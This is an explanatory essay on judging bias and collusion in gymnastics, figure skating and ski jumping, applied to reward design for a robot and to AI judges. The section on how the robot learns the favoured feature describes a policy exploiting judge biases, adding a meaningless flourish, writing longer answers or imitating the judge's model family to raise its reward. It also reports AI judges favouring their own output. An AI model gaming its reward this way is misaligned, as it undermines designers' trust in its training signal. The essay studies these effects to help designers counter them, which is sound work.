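| Discipline | Premium for all gymnasts | Premium for the top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
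| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic and trampoline | None detected | None detected |

For the best men, 0.68 typical errors is between 0.06 and 0.15 points, depending on the apparatus. That can matter in a close final. When Heiniger and Mercier took all-around finals in artistic gymnastics and removed the marks judges gave to gymnasts from their own country, the ranking changed in 42 percent of the finals, although the podium changed in only one.

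Unlike Liu and Shen, Heiniger and Mercier found no significant penalty on rivals in any discipline. This may reflect a difference between the two sports, but the studies also used different methods. Heiniger and Mercier defined rivals as the gymnasts ranked immediately above or below a compatriot, and a judge's penalty can change which gymnasts hold those ranks. They also did not separate rivals who performed before the compatriot from those who performed after, though they expected the order to matter.

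Like the marking score, these estimates rely on the panel's median, so they are least reliable for judges who marked compatriots only once or twice. National averages also hide differences between judges. In men's artistic gymnastics, South Korean judges averaged 0.71 and Dutch judges −0.12, but both countries had good and bad judges.

### Order and reputation

Judges can also favour a competitor they have no connection to. The economists Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found in 2003 that the order of appearance at a leading international music competition influenced the musicians' scores and their later careers. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (2026) cites a study in which performing later helped gymnasts only in women's events, perhaps because judges there also assess artistry. Designers of a reward can easily address order effects by showing each judge the recordings in a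 different random order.

Reputation effects need a different check. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 AI models to judge passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* against versions written by GPT-4. Some saw no author labels, some saw true labels and some saw false ones. Both people and AI models favoured passages labelled as human-written, and the AI models did so more strongly. In a second experiment, which crossed 14 AI judges with 14 AI writers, the effect averaged 25.8 percentage points. Taste in prose cannot explain the shift, because the false labels changed only the supposed author.

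### When an AI judge marks its own work

Judges who provide reward data may favour their former pupils or their own school of dance, as they might a compatriot. The closest equivalent in an AI judge is a preference for its own output or that of a related model. Researchers call this self-preference, and it is easy to overestimate.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI models to choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then had all ten score every selection from 1 to 7. Since the models wrote no prose, they could not recognise their own phrasing. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave the others. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After correcting for the quality of the selections and the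 severity of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

The researchers then labelled selections as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with labelling it as another model's, whichever model had made it. The judges had shown no such bias without labels, but this may not hold for stories or essays, where a model has more clues to authorship.

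For written answers, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with outside gold judgments of the same answers, so that a judge is not called biased for scoring its own good answers highly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this comparison is not enough, because a model that gets a hard question wrong may also be unable to recognise a better answer. They replaced the judge's own poor answer with another model's equally poor one. In one test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own inferior answer a 35 percent chance of being the better one, but only 6.5 percentage points of that were specific to its own work. Across the experiments, the judges' uncertainty accounted for about 90 percent of the measured self-preference.

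Some self-preference remains even when a computer can check the answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio overstates the problem, since GPT-5's verdicts were 97 percent accurate and it rarely passed other models' failing code. A model that misreads a task when writing code may well misread it again when checking the code, so favouritism may not be the cause. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations without a ground truth, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

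An AI judge may also favour AI-like prose, whoever wrote it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human judges found stories by people and by AI largely indistinguishable in quality, while an AI judge gave every AI story a perfect score for originality. One proposed explanation is that AI judges prefer text they find predictable. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that although training made two model families' stories much more predictable, it barely changed how much the models preferred predictable stories when acting as judges.

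### How the robot learns the favoured feature

A policy can exploit a bias without access to the fact that causes it. Suppose half of the recorded dances come from one judge's school, and that judge, who sees the choreographers' names, adds 3 points to each of the school's dances. With nine judges, this raises the average mark for those dances by 0.33 points. Suppose also that a hand flourish appears in 80 percent of the school's dances and 10 percent of the others, and that the dances are otherwise alike.

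The reward model receives the movements but not the names. The school accounts for 89 percent of dances with the flourish and 18 percent of those without it. The reward model therefore assigns the flourish a value of (0.89 − 0.18) × 0.33, or about 0.24 points. The policy adds it to every dance, even though no judge likes flourishes.

New judgments can correct this error, but not the one caused by the fondness for high kicks. The robot's dances carry no choreographer's name, so the judge stops adding points and the flourish loses its value as new marks come in. But if the judge recognises the school by the flourish itself, they will keep adding points, so the robot will keep using it.

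Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI judges favoured wordier answers. If a judge treats length as a sign of care, the policy learns to write longer answers, whether or not it takes more care over them. An AI judge that favours output from its own model family creates a similar problem when its judgements are used to train a related model, because the policy can raise its reward by becoming more like the judge.

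### Excluding the judge, hiding identity or subtracting the bias

The simplest remedy is to exclude judges with a tie to a competitor. FIG avoids using judges from a finalist's country in apparatus finals, and compatriots marked only 4 of 740 performances there in Heiniger and Mercier's data. All-around finals need more judges, and 330 of 1,990 performances had a compatriot on the panel. Liu and Shen recommend keeping the leading skaters' federations off the panel where possible, or else seating judges from all of the contending federations or none. Their results suggest that dropping a judge's marks for compatriots isn't enough, because the judge may also mark down those compatriots' rivals.

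Braeunig points out that excluding a lenient judge's mark lowers a competitor's average, and excluding a strict judge's mark raises it, even if neither judge was biased. Designers should therefore correct for severity before excluding any marks. Replacing an excluded judge is easier for them than for a sports federation, since another expert can mark a recording later. But if the excluded judge is the only expert in a style, the panel loses that judge's taste along with the bias. For AI judges, designers can bar a model from marking its own family's work. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

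To reduce bias without removing any judges, the designers can hide the choreographers' names and show each dance on the same plain animated figure. This should work well against the effects of reputation and labels, but judges may still recognise a choreographer's style. In the experiment with story ingredients, a simple classifier was right 51 percent of the time about which of the ten models had made a selection, compared with 10 percent by chance.

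Where designers can neither exclude the judge nor hide the tie, they can estimate the bias and subtract it. This adds a term to the reward model for individual tastes:

r_j(A) = r(A) + u_j(A) + b_j × T_j(A)

T_j(A) is 1 if judge j has a tie to dance A and 0 otherwise, and b_j is the bonus the judge gives a dance for such a tie. After fitting the model, the designers set T_j(A) to 0 for every dance, which removes the bonus and keeps the rest of the judge's opinion.

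Subtracting the same average bonus from every judge's scores for compatriots is risky. Liu and Shen's estimates for individual judges had a median of 1.65 percent, but a tenth were below 0.13 percent and a tenth above 3.30 percent. Subtracting 1.65 percent from the scores of a judge whose true bonus was 0.13 percent would turn a small advantage for the compatriot into a large disadvantage. Designers should therefore estimate each judge's bonus separately, but shrink the estimates towards the average because noise accounts for some of the spread.

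Subtracting b_j can remove real taste when the tie and the style always occur together. If every flamenco dance in the data comes from one judge's pupils, the model cannot separate the judge's taste for flamenco from favouritism towards the pupils, and b_j may absorb both. The designers then need flamenco dances by strangers, or marks for the same dances with and without names. Suppose the judge gives the pupils' dances 8 and other dances 6 when the names are visible, but 7 and 6 when they are hidden. Seeing the names added 1 point, which the designers can subtract. The remaining 1-point gap may reflect a love of flamenco, or the judge may have recognised the pupils anyway. Subtracting both points would risk teaching the robot that this judge values flamenco less than they do.

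## Collusion between judges

Subtracting a judge's bonus for former pupils works only if the other judges don't favour those pupils too. Suppose three of the nine judges agree to add 3 points to dances by any of their former pupils. Each of those dances gains 1 point on the panel's average. When the first judge marks a dance by their own former pupil, the bonus appears to be only 2.25 points when compared with the other eight judges' average, because two of those eight have also added 3. Subtracting 2.25 points from the first judge's mark lowers the panel's average by 0.25, so the robot still trains on a score that is 0.75 points too high.

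### Three identical marks

Designers may notice that three judges keep giving the same marks, but they rarely know whether the judges have made a deal. A match on a single dance means little. If each judge independently gives a 7 half the time, a 6 a quarter of the time and an 8 a quarter of the time, all three will match on about one dance in six. They would match on ten dances in a row only about once in 100 million times, so after ten straight matches the designers can be confident that the judges' marks are not independent.

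The three judges may have made a deal, or they may have trained at the same school and value the same things. Two may be copying the third. All three may also have asked the same language model for marks, without knowing that the others did.

| Cause | If the judges work in separate rooms | If one of the three leaves the panel | Where the marks match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same school | Marks still match | The other two don't change | Most dances |
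| Copying | Marks diverge | The copiers change if their source left | Most dances |
| Deal | Marks match if the judges settled them beforehand | Favours to the absent judge's pupils stop | Mainly dances by the three judges' pupils |
| Same language model | Marks match until the judges lose access to it | The other two don't change | Most dances, and the model gives similar marks |

Isolating the judges is the easiest test to run, but it can't break a deal they made the day before. Reciprocity is better evidence of a deal. If judge 1 favours judge 2's pupils only when judge 2 is there to return the favour, shared taste is a poor explanation, because taste shouldn't depend on who else is marking. Shared factual mistakes are also evidence of a deal. Three judges from one school might all like the same kind of turn, but they are unlikely to independently credit the robot with a turn it never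 made.

### The 1998 and 2002 Olympic scandals

Two figure skating judges have given firsthand accounts of deals or pressure. According to Time (2002), the Canadian judge Jean Senft had heard colleagues agree on results in advance, and skating officials asked her for proof. At the 1998 Olympics she recorded a phone call in which the Ukrainian judge Yuri Balkov offered to support a Canadian ice dance couple if she voted for the Ukrainians. The ISU suspended Balkov for a year and Senft for six months. The ISU had earlier reprimanded Senft for national bias, but Penner (2002), in *Olympic Insider*, reports that the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned that ruling after she produced her recordings.

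The offer of a trade is well established. Sports Illustrated's *Thorny Issue* (2002) reports that Senft also believed French and Eastern European judges had agreed to keep the Canadian couple off the podium. The couple finished fourth, but the wider deal remained an allegation.

The evidence from the 2002 pairs event is less clear. Judges from China, France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine placed a Russian pair first. Judges from Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States preferred a Canadian pair, who had skated cleanly while the Russians made one obvious mistake. At a meeting the next day, the French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, broke down and said that the head of her federation, Didier Gailhaguet, had told her which pair to put first. The Canadians also received gold medals within days.

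Le Gougne soon took this back. She told a French newspaper that she had thought the Russians were best, and later said that ISU officials had harassed her into accusing Gailhaguet. After hearing 13 witnesses, the ISU's council found that she had voted on Gailhaguet's orders and failed to report him. Both received three-year bans and denied wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *French Skategate Pair Frozen Out* (2002). Deseret News (2002) reported that they complained that the ISU had not called the other four judges who voted for the Russians.

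The council's finding concerns an instruction within one federation. The better-known claim, that France traded its pairs vote for Russian help in ice dance, is an allegation. In February the ISU's president said there was no evidence of Russian involvement, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Canadian skating pair awarded gold medal*. In July US prosecutors charged Alimzhan Tokhtakhounov, whom they described as a figure in Russian organised crime, with arranging such a trade. The prosecutors relied on wiretapped phone calls, and Russian officials called the story a fantasy, according to CBS News' *Reputed Mobster Held In Skate-Gate*. Twelve years later Tokhtakhounov was living in Moscow and nobody had enforced the arrest warrant, according to Good Morning America (2014).

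The ice dance marks don't show whether judges traded votes. The French couple won by five judges to four, but the Russian judge placed them second, behind a Russian couple. If there was a trade, that judge did not vote as promised, although others might have.

Part of the split also has an innocent explanation. Sports Illustrated noted that many judges from former Soviet republics lived in Moscow or St Petersburg and had trained in Russia. The event's American referee preferred the Canadians but thought the result was close. A former Olympic judge told The Christian Science Monitor that judges' culture slightly influences how they see the artistic side (*The cultural vagaries behind ice-judging 'madness'*). Shared training explains the French vote less well.

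Statistics could not distinguish between these explanations either. Linacre (2002), in *Judging Debacle in Pairs Figure Skating*, looked for common patterns in the judges' biases and found one shared by the Russian, Ukrainian, French and Polish judges. This pattern had an eigenvalue of 3.8, whereas independent judging should rarely produce one above about 1.4. Linacre acknowledged that this did not prove collusion. Judges from the same school could produce a large eigenvalue without speaking to each other.

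### Who supplies a compatriot's advantage

Evidence from many competitions can distinguish a deal between judges from a shared taste better than one disputed final can. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz compared the marks that the same skaters received with and without a compatriot on the panel. He concluded that the other judges react to the compatriot's presence. His skating data came from 16 events in the two seasons up to the 2002 scandal.

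When a skater had a compatriot on the panel, the compatriot's mark rose by about three times as much as each other judge's mark. Suppose the compatriot adds 0.3 marks and each of the other eight judges adds 0.1. The additions come to

0.3 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.1

The eight other judges contribute 0.8 of this, or 73 percent, even though each adds little. On a panel of eight, the seven others would contribute 0.7 of 1.0, or 70 percent. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz (2012) puts the other judges' share at 70 to 75 percent.

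Comparing the judges within one panel misses most of this advantage. In the example, the compatriot's mark is only 0.2 above the others', which seems to add 0.02 to the average of nine marks, but the skater's average actually rose by 0.12.

Taste cannot easily explain why the other judges' marks change. A German judge may dislike a Ukrainian style of skating, but that dislike should be the same whether or not a Ukrainian judge is on the panel. Zitzewitz therefore read the change as a sign of vote trading. He also tested every way of dividing the ten largest skating countries into two blocs. The best fit put Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one bloc and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other. These blocs resemble the split in the 2002 pairs event, which he had left out of the analysis. The blocs are weaker evidence of a deal than the change in marks, since countries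 in a bloc may also share a style.

Ski jumping judges favour compatriots too, but Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, reports that the other four judges lowered their marks very slightly, leaving the jumper no better off. For example, if the jumper's compatriot on the panel adds 0.4 points, the other judges cancel this by deducting 0.1 each. He suggests that incentives are part of the reason, because the international ski federation chose the least biased judges for the Olympics, while national skating federations chose the most biased.

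The offsetting may not have lasted. *Ski Jumping Judging Bias* (2022) describes an analysis of about 15,000 jumps between 2010 and 2017. Judges still favoured compatriots, but the other judges did not give those jumpers significantly lower marks, which would have offset the bonus, or significantly higher marks, which would have suggested vote trading.

Offsetting would cause trouble for reward designers, even though it sounds fair. In the example, the compatriot's mark is 0.5 points above the others'. If the designers subtract all of that from one of five marks, the average falls by 0.1, and the jumper is worse off than under honest judging. The designers would do better to hide from each judge who else is marking and what ties they have, so that no judge tries to correct for another.

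### Trades across disciplines and the case against them

Judges on different panels can also trade votes. In the alleged 2002 deal, one vote was in pairs and the other in ice dance. Zitzewitz therefore tested whether skaters did better when a compatriot was judging a different discipline at the same event. He used 107 events from 2003 to 2009. The ISU hid which judge gave which mark during those years, so he could not repeat the earlier decomposition.

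A compatriot on the skater's own panel raised the sum of the execution and component marks by 0.390 points. A compatriot on another discipline's panel raised it by 0.094, about a quarter as much. The second judge never marked the skater, so that judge's taste or loyalty could not have raised the score directly. The result suggests some trading continued after the scandal, though on a small scale.

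Performance quality could be a more innocent explanation for both findings, since a federation's judges may be on the panel just when its skaters are improving. Zitzewitz partly addressed this by finding that the base values of the skaters' programmes, which measure difficulty, did not change when a compatriot was on the panel. But a skater can improve in ways that base values don't capture, for instance by working with a better choreographer.

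Liu and Shen tested this explanation with data from 2016 to 2026, controlling for skaters' earlier placings at world championships, their choreographers, their start positions and other signs of quality. Without these controls, judges marked a skater 0.27 percent of the scale higher when another judge on the panel was from the skater's country. With them, the figure was 0.135 percent, which is not significantly different from zero. The judge from the skater's country marked the skater 1.86 percent higher, which is about 14 times the other judges' figure rather than three times.

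On a panel of nine, these estimates imply that the other judges account for about 37 percent of the total advantage. The top of the 95 percent confidence interval for their contribution implies a share of about 61 percent, still below Zitzewitz's figure. But the two studies cover different periods, and judges may have traded more votes before 2002, when the scoring system was also different. Liu and Shen's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that other judges account for most of the advantage today, but weaker evidence against the older estimate.

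Some of the effect remained after the controls. On component marks alone, judges still gave skaters from a fellow judge's country 0.25 percent more, a statistically significant difference. Liu and Shen decline to call this vote trading, because courtesy would produce the same pattern. A judge may not want to offend a colleague by giving their skater a low mark, particularly since the ISU now publishes every mark with the judge's name. This requires no agreement, and the judge may expect nothing in return. To distinguish courtesy from trading, one would need to know whether judges favour a colleague's skaters more when that colleague has favoured theirs.

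Marks can also depend on who else is on the panel because judges are competing rather than colluding. Liu and Shen found that between 2018 and 2022, judges gave compatriots a larger bonus in the second segment when more of the close rivals still to skate had compatriots on the panel. The bonus was larger by 0.42 percent of the scale when all of those rivals had a compatriot judging than when none did. The judges were apparently trying to match the bias they expected from others. The pattern disappeared from the 2022–23 season.

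### Paying judges without a ground truth

If collusion is hard to detect, designers might try to make honesty pay better than collusion. Several schemes do this without needing the right answer. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays a judge according to how well their report predicts another judge's report.

Suppose half of the robot's dances are good and half are poor, and each judge independently forms the right impression 80 percent of the time. If one judge thinks a dance is good, a second judge will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If the first judge thinks it is poor, the second will think it is good with probability 0.32. The designers therefore treat a report of "good" as the forecast p = 0.68 and a report of "poor" as p = 0.32. They pay the first judge by the rule that Li and colleagues used to train AI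 judges, 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the second judge reports "good" and 0 otherwise. A judge who thinks the dance is good earns more on average by reporting honestly (0.78) than by reporting "poor" (0.65).

A judge earns more by reporting honestly only if the second judge is honest, the designers know roughly how often judges agree, and her own impression is a useful clue to what others will say. The last condition fails when only one judge notices that a dance lags behind the music. She expects the others to report "good" whatever she has seen, so she earns more by reporting "good" too.

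Collusion breaks the scheme more thoroughly. If the judges agree to call every dance good, each earns 0.90 without having to watch, compared with 0.78 for judging honestly. Any reward for agreement carries this risk, including a reputation for marking close to the panel. A gymnastics judge who knew colleagues' marks in advance could get an excellent marking score from FIG.

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a correction that uses many tasks. It pays two judges the rate at which they agree on the same dance, minus the rate at which one judge's report on one dance matches the other's report on a different dance. Honest judges in the example agree on 68 percent of shared dances and match on 50 percent of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.18. Judges who always say "good" match 100 percent of the time in both cases, so they earn 0.

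Judges can still profit by coordinating on something that varies from dance to dance. Suppose they all copy their answers from one language model, which rates half of the dances as good. They agree on every shared dance and match on half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 0.50, nearly three times the honest payment. They could coordinate equally well on the choreographer's name. The scheme pays for shared information but provides no way to check that the information came from watching the dance.

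The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, does not require designers to know how often judges agree. Each judge gives an answer and also predicts what share of the judges will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

with a further payment for accurate predictions. The average is a geometric mean. If 30 percent of judges prefer the risky dance but the average prediction was 20 percent, those judges score ln(0.30 / 0.20), or 0.41. The other 70 percent score ln(0.70 / 0.80), or −0.13.

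The scheme rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Honest answers tend to qualify because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who loves risky dances will usually give a higher estimate of how many people share that taste than others do, and so will expect the average estimate to be too low.

Prelec's result assumes a large number of judges who start from the same beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same opinion. Nine experts from different schools meet neither condition, and one vote changes an answer's share by 11 percentage points. Judges can also collude by choosing the risky dance while predicting that hardly anyone will, which makes their answer look surprisingly common. The truth serum suits a large survey of annotators who don't know each other better than a small panel of colleagues.

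None of these payments would remove a sincere bias, because they encourage judges to report what they think, and a judge may honestly think a former pupil's dance is the best.

### Judges who share a language model

Annotators who never communicate can still produce coordinated data if they ask the same language model for answers. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in a 2025 paper that about 30 percent of online workers on a summarising task had used one. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. In a survey that Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero published the same year, 34 percent of participants said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions.

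Both figures concern writing tasks, where using a language model saves a lot of effort. Someone choosing between two chatbot answers has less to gain from copying, so the rate in preference data may be lower. But models have improved greatly since these studies collected their data.

If three of the nine dance judges copy from one model, a pooled reward counts that model's answer three times, as if it came from three experts. The judges may also reproduce the model's quirks. For example, a person who copied Music Flamingo's answers would nearly always choose the second clip. Designers can look for such quirks by giving the same recordings, in a different order, to the models that judges are likely to have used. Agreement with a model on an obvious choice is weak evidence of copying, since an honest judge would often agree with it too.

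An organised group of judges could influence preference data by consistently favouring one kind of output. Assigning comparisons randomly makes this harder because members can't choose which ones they receive. It also lets designers fairly compare the group's choices with those of other judges on similar work.

Panels of only AI judges have the same weakness even without collusion, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The test questions had correct answers, so the 60 percent figure does not measure how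 strongly models share errors of taste. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of a large panel. If the errors of n judges have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.8. Adding more judges of the same kind can never raise it above 2.

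Agreement among AI judges does not reveal these shared errors. Sunkavalli's figures suggest that averaging four AI judges would make essay scores fairly reliable, but any mistake that all twelve judges made about an essay counts as a real difference between essays in those figures. The judges' scores correlate only modestly with human scores, so they may contain such mistakes.

Human judges may make different mistakes from AI judges, as they did in Cong and colleagues' study. Adding one careful human to a panel of nine AI judges might therefore help more than adding a tenth model, provided the human doesn't consult a model.

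## Means, trimmed means and medians on a judging panel

Designers need a rule for combining nine judges' marks into one score. Skating used a form of median until the 2002 scandal and now uses a trimmed mean. The rules differ in how far one dishonest judge can move the result and in how many judges are needed to control it.

### One inflated mark

Suppose nine judges give a dance 8.00, 8.25, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75, 8.75 and 9.00. The mean, the trimmed mean and the median are all 8.50. One of the judges who gave 8.25 then raises that mark to 9.25 to help a former pupil. The mean rises by 0.111 and the trimmed mean by 0.107, but the median does not change.

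Trimming helps so little because the 9.00, which used to be dropped as the highest mark, now counts, and the 9.25 is dropped instead. The seven remaining marks have lost an 8.25 and gained a 9.00, which raises the trimmed mean by 0.75/7, or 0.107. The median is the fifth mark in order, which is still 8.50.

Trimming does limit how far one judge can move the result. If the same judge gives a 10, the mean rises by 0.194 but the trimmed mean still rises by only 0.107, because every mark above 9.00 has the same effect on it. This limit fails once a second judge also gives a high mark, since the rule drops only one of the two. In the table below, judges switch to a 10 one after another, starting with those who gave the lowest marks.

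| Judges who switch to 10 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 8.72 | 8.61 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 9.11 | 9.07 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 9.28 | 9.29 | 9.00 |
| 5 | 9.44 | 9.50 | 10.00 |

With up to four dishonest judges, the median moves less than the mean or the trimmed mean, and it can't exceed the highest honest mark. A fifth dishonest judge raises the median to 10, above both averages.

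### How much bias survives trimming

Liu and Shen calculated how much protection trimming gives a nine-judge panel on average. They assume that the judges' marks are independent and normally distributed around the performance's quality, with standard deviation σ, and that one judge adds a premium. Without trimming, the panel's score would rise by a ninth of the premium.

A tiny premium gets through in full. The biased judge's mark is then about as likely as any other to be the highest or lowest, so the rule drops it two times in nine. The other seven times, it counts for a seventh of the average instead of a ninth. Since 7/9 × 1/7 = 1/9, trimming removes nothing on average. As the premium grows, the judge's mark is more often the highest, and raising it further has less effect. Compared with an untrimmed mean, the share of any small further increase that gets through is

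(9/7) × (1 − P(highest) − P(lowest))

where the two probabilities are the chances that the biased judge's mark is the panel's highest or lowest.

Liu and Shen estimated compatriot premiums for individual judges. Trimming leaves about 97 percent of the median premium and 87.5 percent of the premium at the 95th percentile. Their formula implies that trimming removes half of a premium only when the premium reaches about 3.6σ, which would have been 13 points in the 2026 Olympic free dance.

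This calculation covers one biased judge. If two judges had the same bias, more of it would reach the panel's score, as in the table. The calculation also trims whole scores, whereas the ISU trims each element and component separately. Liu and Shen applied both methods to the 2026 Games and found the same winner in all 16 segments.

### The 2026 ice dance dispute

The French couple won the 2026 Olympic ice dance title by 1.43 points, and many fans blamed the French judge. The Express Tribune's *Winter Olympics judge faces rigging claims after ice dance gold score dispute* (2026) reports that her free dance marks came to 137.45 for the French and 129.74 for the Americans. Every other judge gave the Americans at least 130.

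The ISU said it had full confidence in the scores, according to Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026). It said that judges on any panel will differ, and that it typically drops the highest and lowest scores "for each element", which reduces the effect of outliers. It also cited the technical panel's checks and a committee that reviews the officials' work.

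Trimming removes single marks, never a judge's total, so the ISU did not discard the French judge's low total for the Americans. A judge can have the lowest total on a panel while rarely being the only one to give the lowest mark, and the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) shows that this happened in the free dance. Of the twelve marks the French judge gave the Americans, only one, a 9.50 for Presentation, was lower than every other judge's. Eight others tied for the lowest, so dropping one low mark left an equal one in the average. On the remaining three, another judge was lower.

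With these marks and the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) for the rhythm dance, the first segment, a reader can recalculate the final result under other rules.

| Rule applied to each element and component | Winner | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | French couple | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean (the official rule) | French couple | 1.4 |
| Median | American couple | 1.3 |
| Trimmed mean without the French judge in the free dance | French couple | 0.4 |
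| Trimmed mean without the French judge in either dance | American couple | 0.5 |

Trimming widened the French couple's lead, partly because it dropped isolated low marks for them. For example, one judge gave their twizzles, a series of fast travelling turns, a grade of 0 when the others gave between 2 and 4.

AP reported that the Americans would have won gold without the French judge's score. Removing her marks from both dances does give the Americans gold, but removing them only from the free dance, where she favored the French by the widest margin, does not change the winner.

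The median favors the Americans, but less decisively than it seems to. On three of their elements, five judges gave a 5 and four gave a 4. If one of the five had given a 4 instead, the median would have fallen from 5 to 4. On the couple's most valuable lift, that change would have lowered the score by 0.96 points under the median, compared with 0.14 under the trimmed mean. So a median of coarse grades can depend heavily on one judge when the panel splits almost evenly.

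### Redrawing the Olympic panels

Random draws had already affected the result by determining who sat on the panels. Each Olympic event typically has a pool of 13 judges. A draw picks nine for the first segment. The other four judge the second, along with five drawn from the first nine. This allows 90,090 different pairs of panels.

Liu and Shen first asked how often honest disagreement alone would change the champion. They treated the official scores as the true quality of each performance and repeatedly simulated the judging, giving every judge random errors of the size seen at the event. The ice dance champion changed in 32 to 34 percent of the simulations, and the women's champion in 14 to 19 percent.

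They then added bias. Judges who had sat on the real panels kept their marks, with a small adjustment for who else was on the new panel. For other judges, they used the skater's typical mark, adjusted by the estimated premium for compatriots or penalty for rivals. The ice dance title now went to a different couple in 45 to 57 percent of the redraws, and the women's title to a different skater in 20 to 27 percent, depending on how the simulation treated honest disagreement. The men's and pairs' champions won every time, since each led by more than ten points.

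The table gives the chance that the French couple leads each dance, depending on which of the two interested judges is on the panel. These figures include random disagreement.

| Judges on the panel | French lead rhythm dance | French lead free dance |
|---|---|---|
| French judge only | 64.8% | 85.0% |
| Both | 41.8% | 74.5% |
| Neither | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| American judge only | 11.6% | 48.7% |

In Milan, the French judge sat on both panels and the American judge only on the second.

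The difference between the two sets of redraws is only a rough measure of what bias adds, because the first set centres every judge's marks on the official scores while the second builds on the judges' actual marks. The results still support the first half of the ISU's defence, since honest judges can easily disagree enough to change a close result. They don't support the second half, because the official rule left most of a typical bias in the score.

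### Majority rule and random dropping

Before 2002, each judge's marks served only to rank the skaters, and the skater with the best median rank won. As Zitzewitz explains, a skater whom five of nine judges placed first would win even if the other four placed that skater last. The economists Gilbert Bassett and Joseph Persky argued in 1994 that this rule protects well against a minority of dishonest judges. Zitzewitz worries that it may encourage a majority to manipulate the result. The five-to-four vote in the 2002 pairs event also shows why someone might put pressure on a single judge, because on an evenly divided panel one changed vote decides the title, however slight that judge's preference.

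Another weakness of ranks is that, unlike marks, they depend on who else competes. A new competitor can reverse the order of two skaters even if no judge changes their mind about those two.

From the 2002–03 season, the ISU enlarged its panels and dropped some judges' scores at random. Under the scoring system that followed, a typical panel had twelve judges. A computer removed three judges' scores, and the trimmed mean of the other nine became the final score. The ISU argued that judges would need a larger coalition to be certain of controlling the result.

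If a majority of the nine counted judges decides, a coalition needs eight of the twelve judges to be certain of holding five of those nine votes. It would need seven if all twelve votes counted, so most of the extra protection over a nine-judge panel comes from having more judges. A coalition of six could only tie a full vote, but would have a majority in half of the random draws.

Randomly dropping three of twelve judges adds noise without reducing one judge's average influence on a mean. Each judge counts three quarters of the time, with a weight of 1/9 instead of 1/12, and 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/12. The statistician John Emerson examined the women's short programme at the 2006 European Championships. Only 50 of the 220 possible nine-judge panels would have given the same ranking, according to Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance*. Irina Slutskaya would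 have led in every case, but the next four skaters were within 0.84 points of each other. More than half of the panels would have placed Sarah Meier lower than her official third place. At that year's world championships, according to Zitzewitz, the silver and bronze medallists in pairs would have swapped places if all the judges' scores had counted.

There is little sign that random dropping made judges more honest. Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose by about 20 percent after the change, although the increase was not statistically significant. In the same season, the ISU also began hiding which judge gave which mark, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of random dropping.

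### When exaggeration doesn't pay

A stronger argument for the median is that it can remove a judge's reason to exaggerate. Suppose a judge believes a dance deserves 8.25 and wants the panel's result as close to that as possible. The economist Duncan Black called such preferences single-peaked in 1948, because the judge has one favourite result and likes others less the further they are above or below it.

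The mean of the nine marks in the first example is 8.50, which is higher than this judge wants. The judge can lower it to exactly 8.25 by giving a 6.00 instead of an honest 8.25. Under the trimmed mean, the same lie still helps a little, lowering the result to 8.46. Under the median, it has no effect, because the judge's honest mark was already below the median. Raising the mark could only push the median up, further from what the judge wants. So under the median, the judge's best choice is to mark honestly, whatever the others do.

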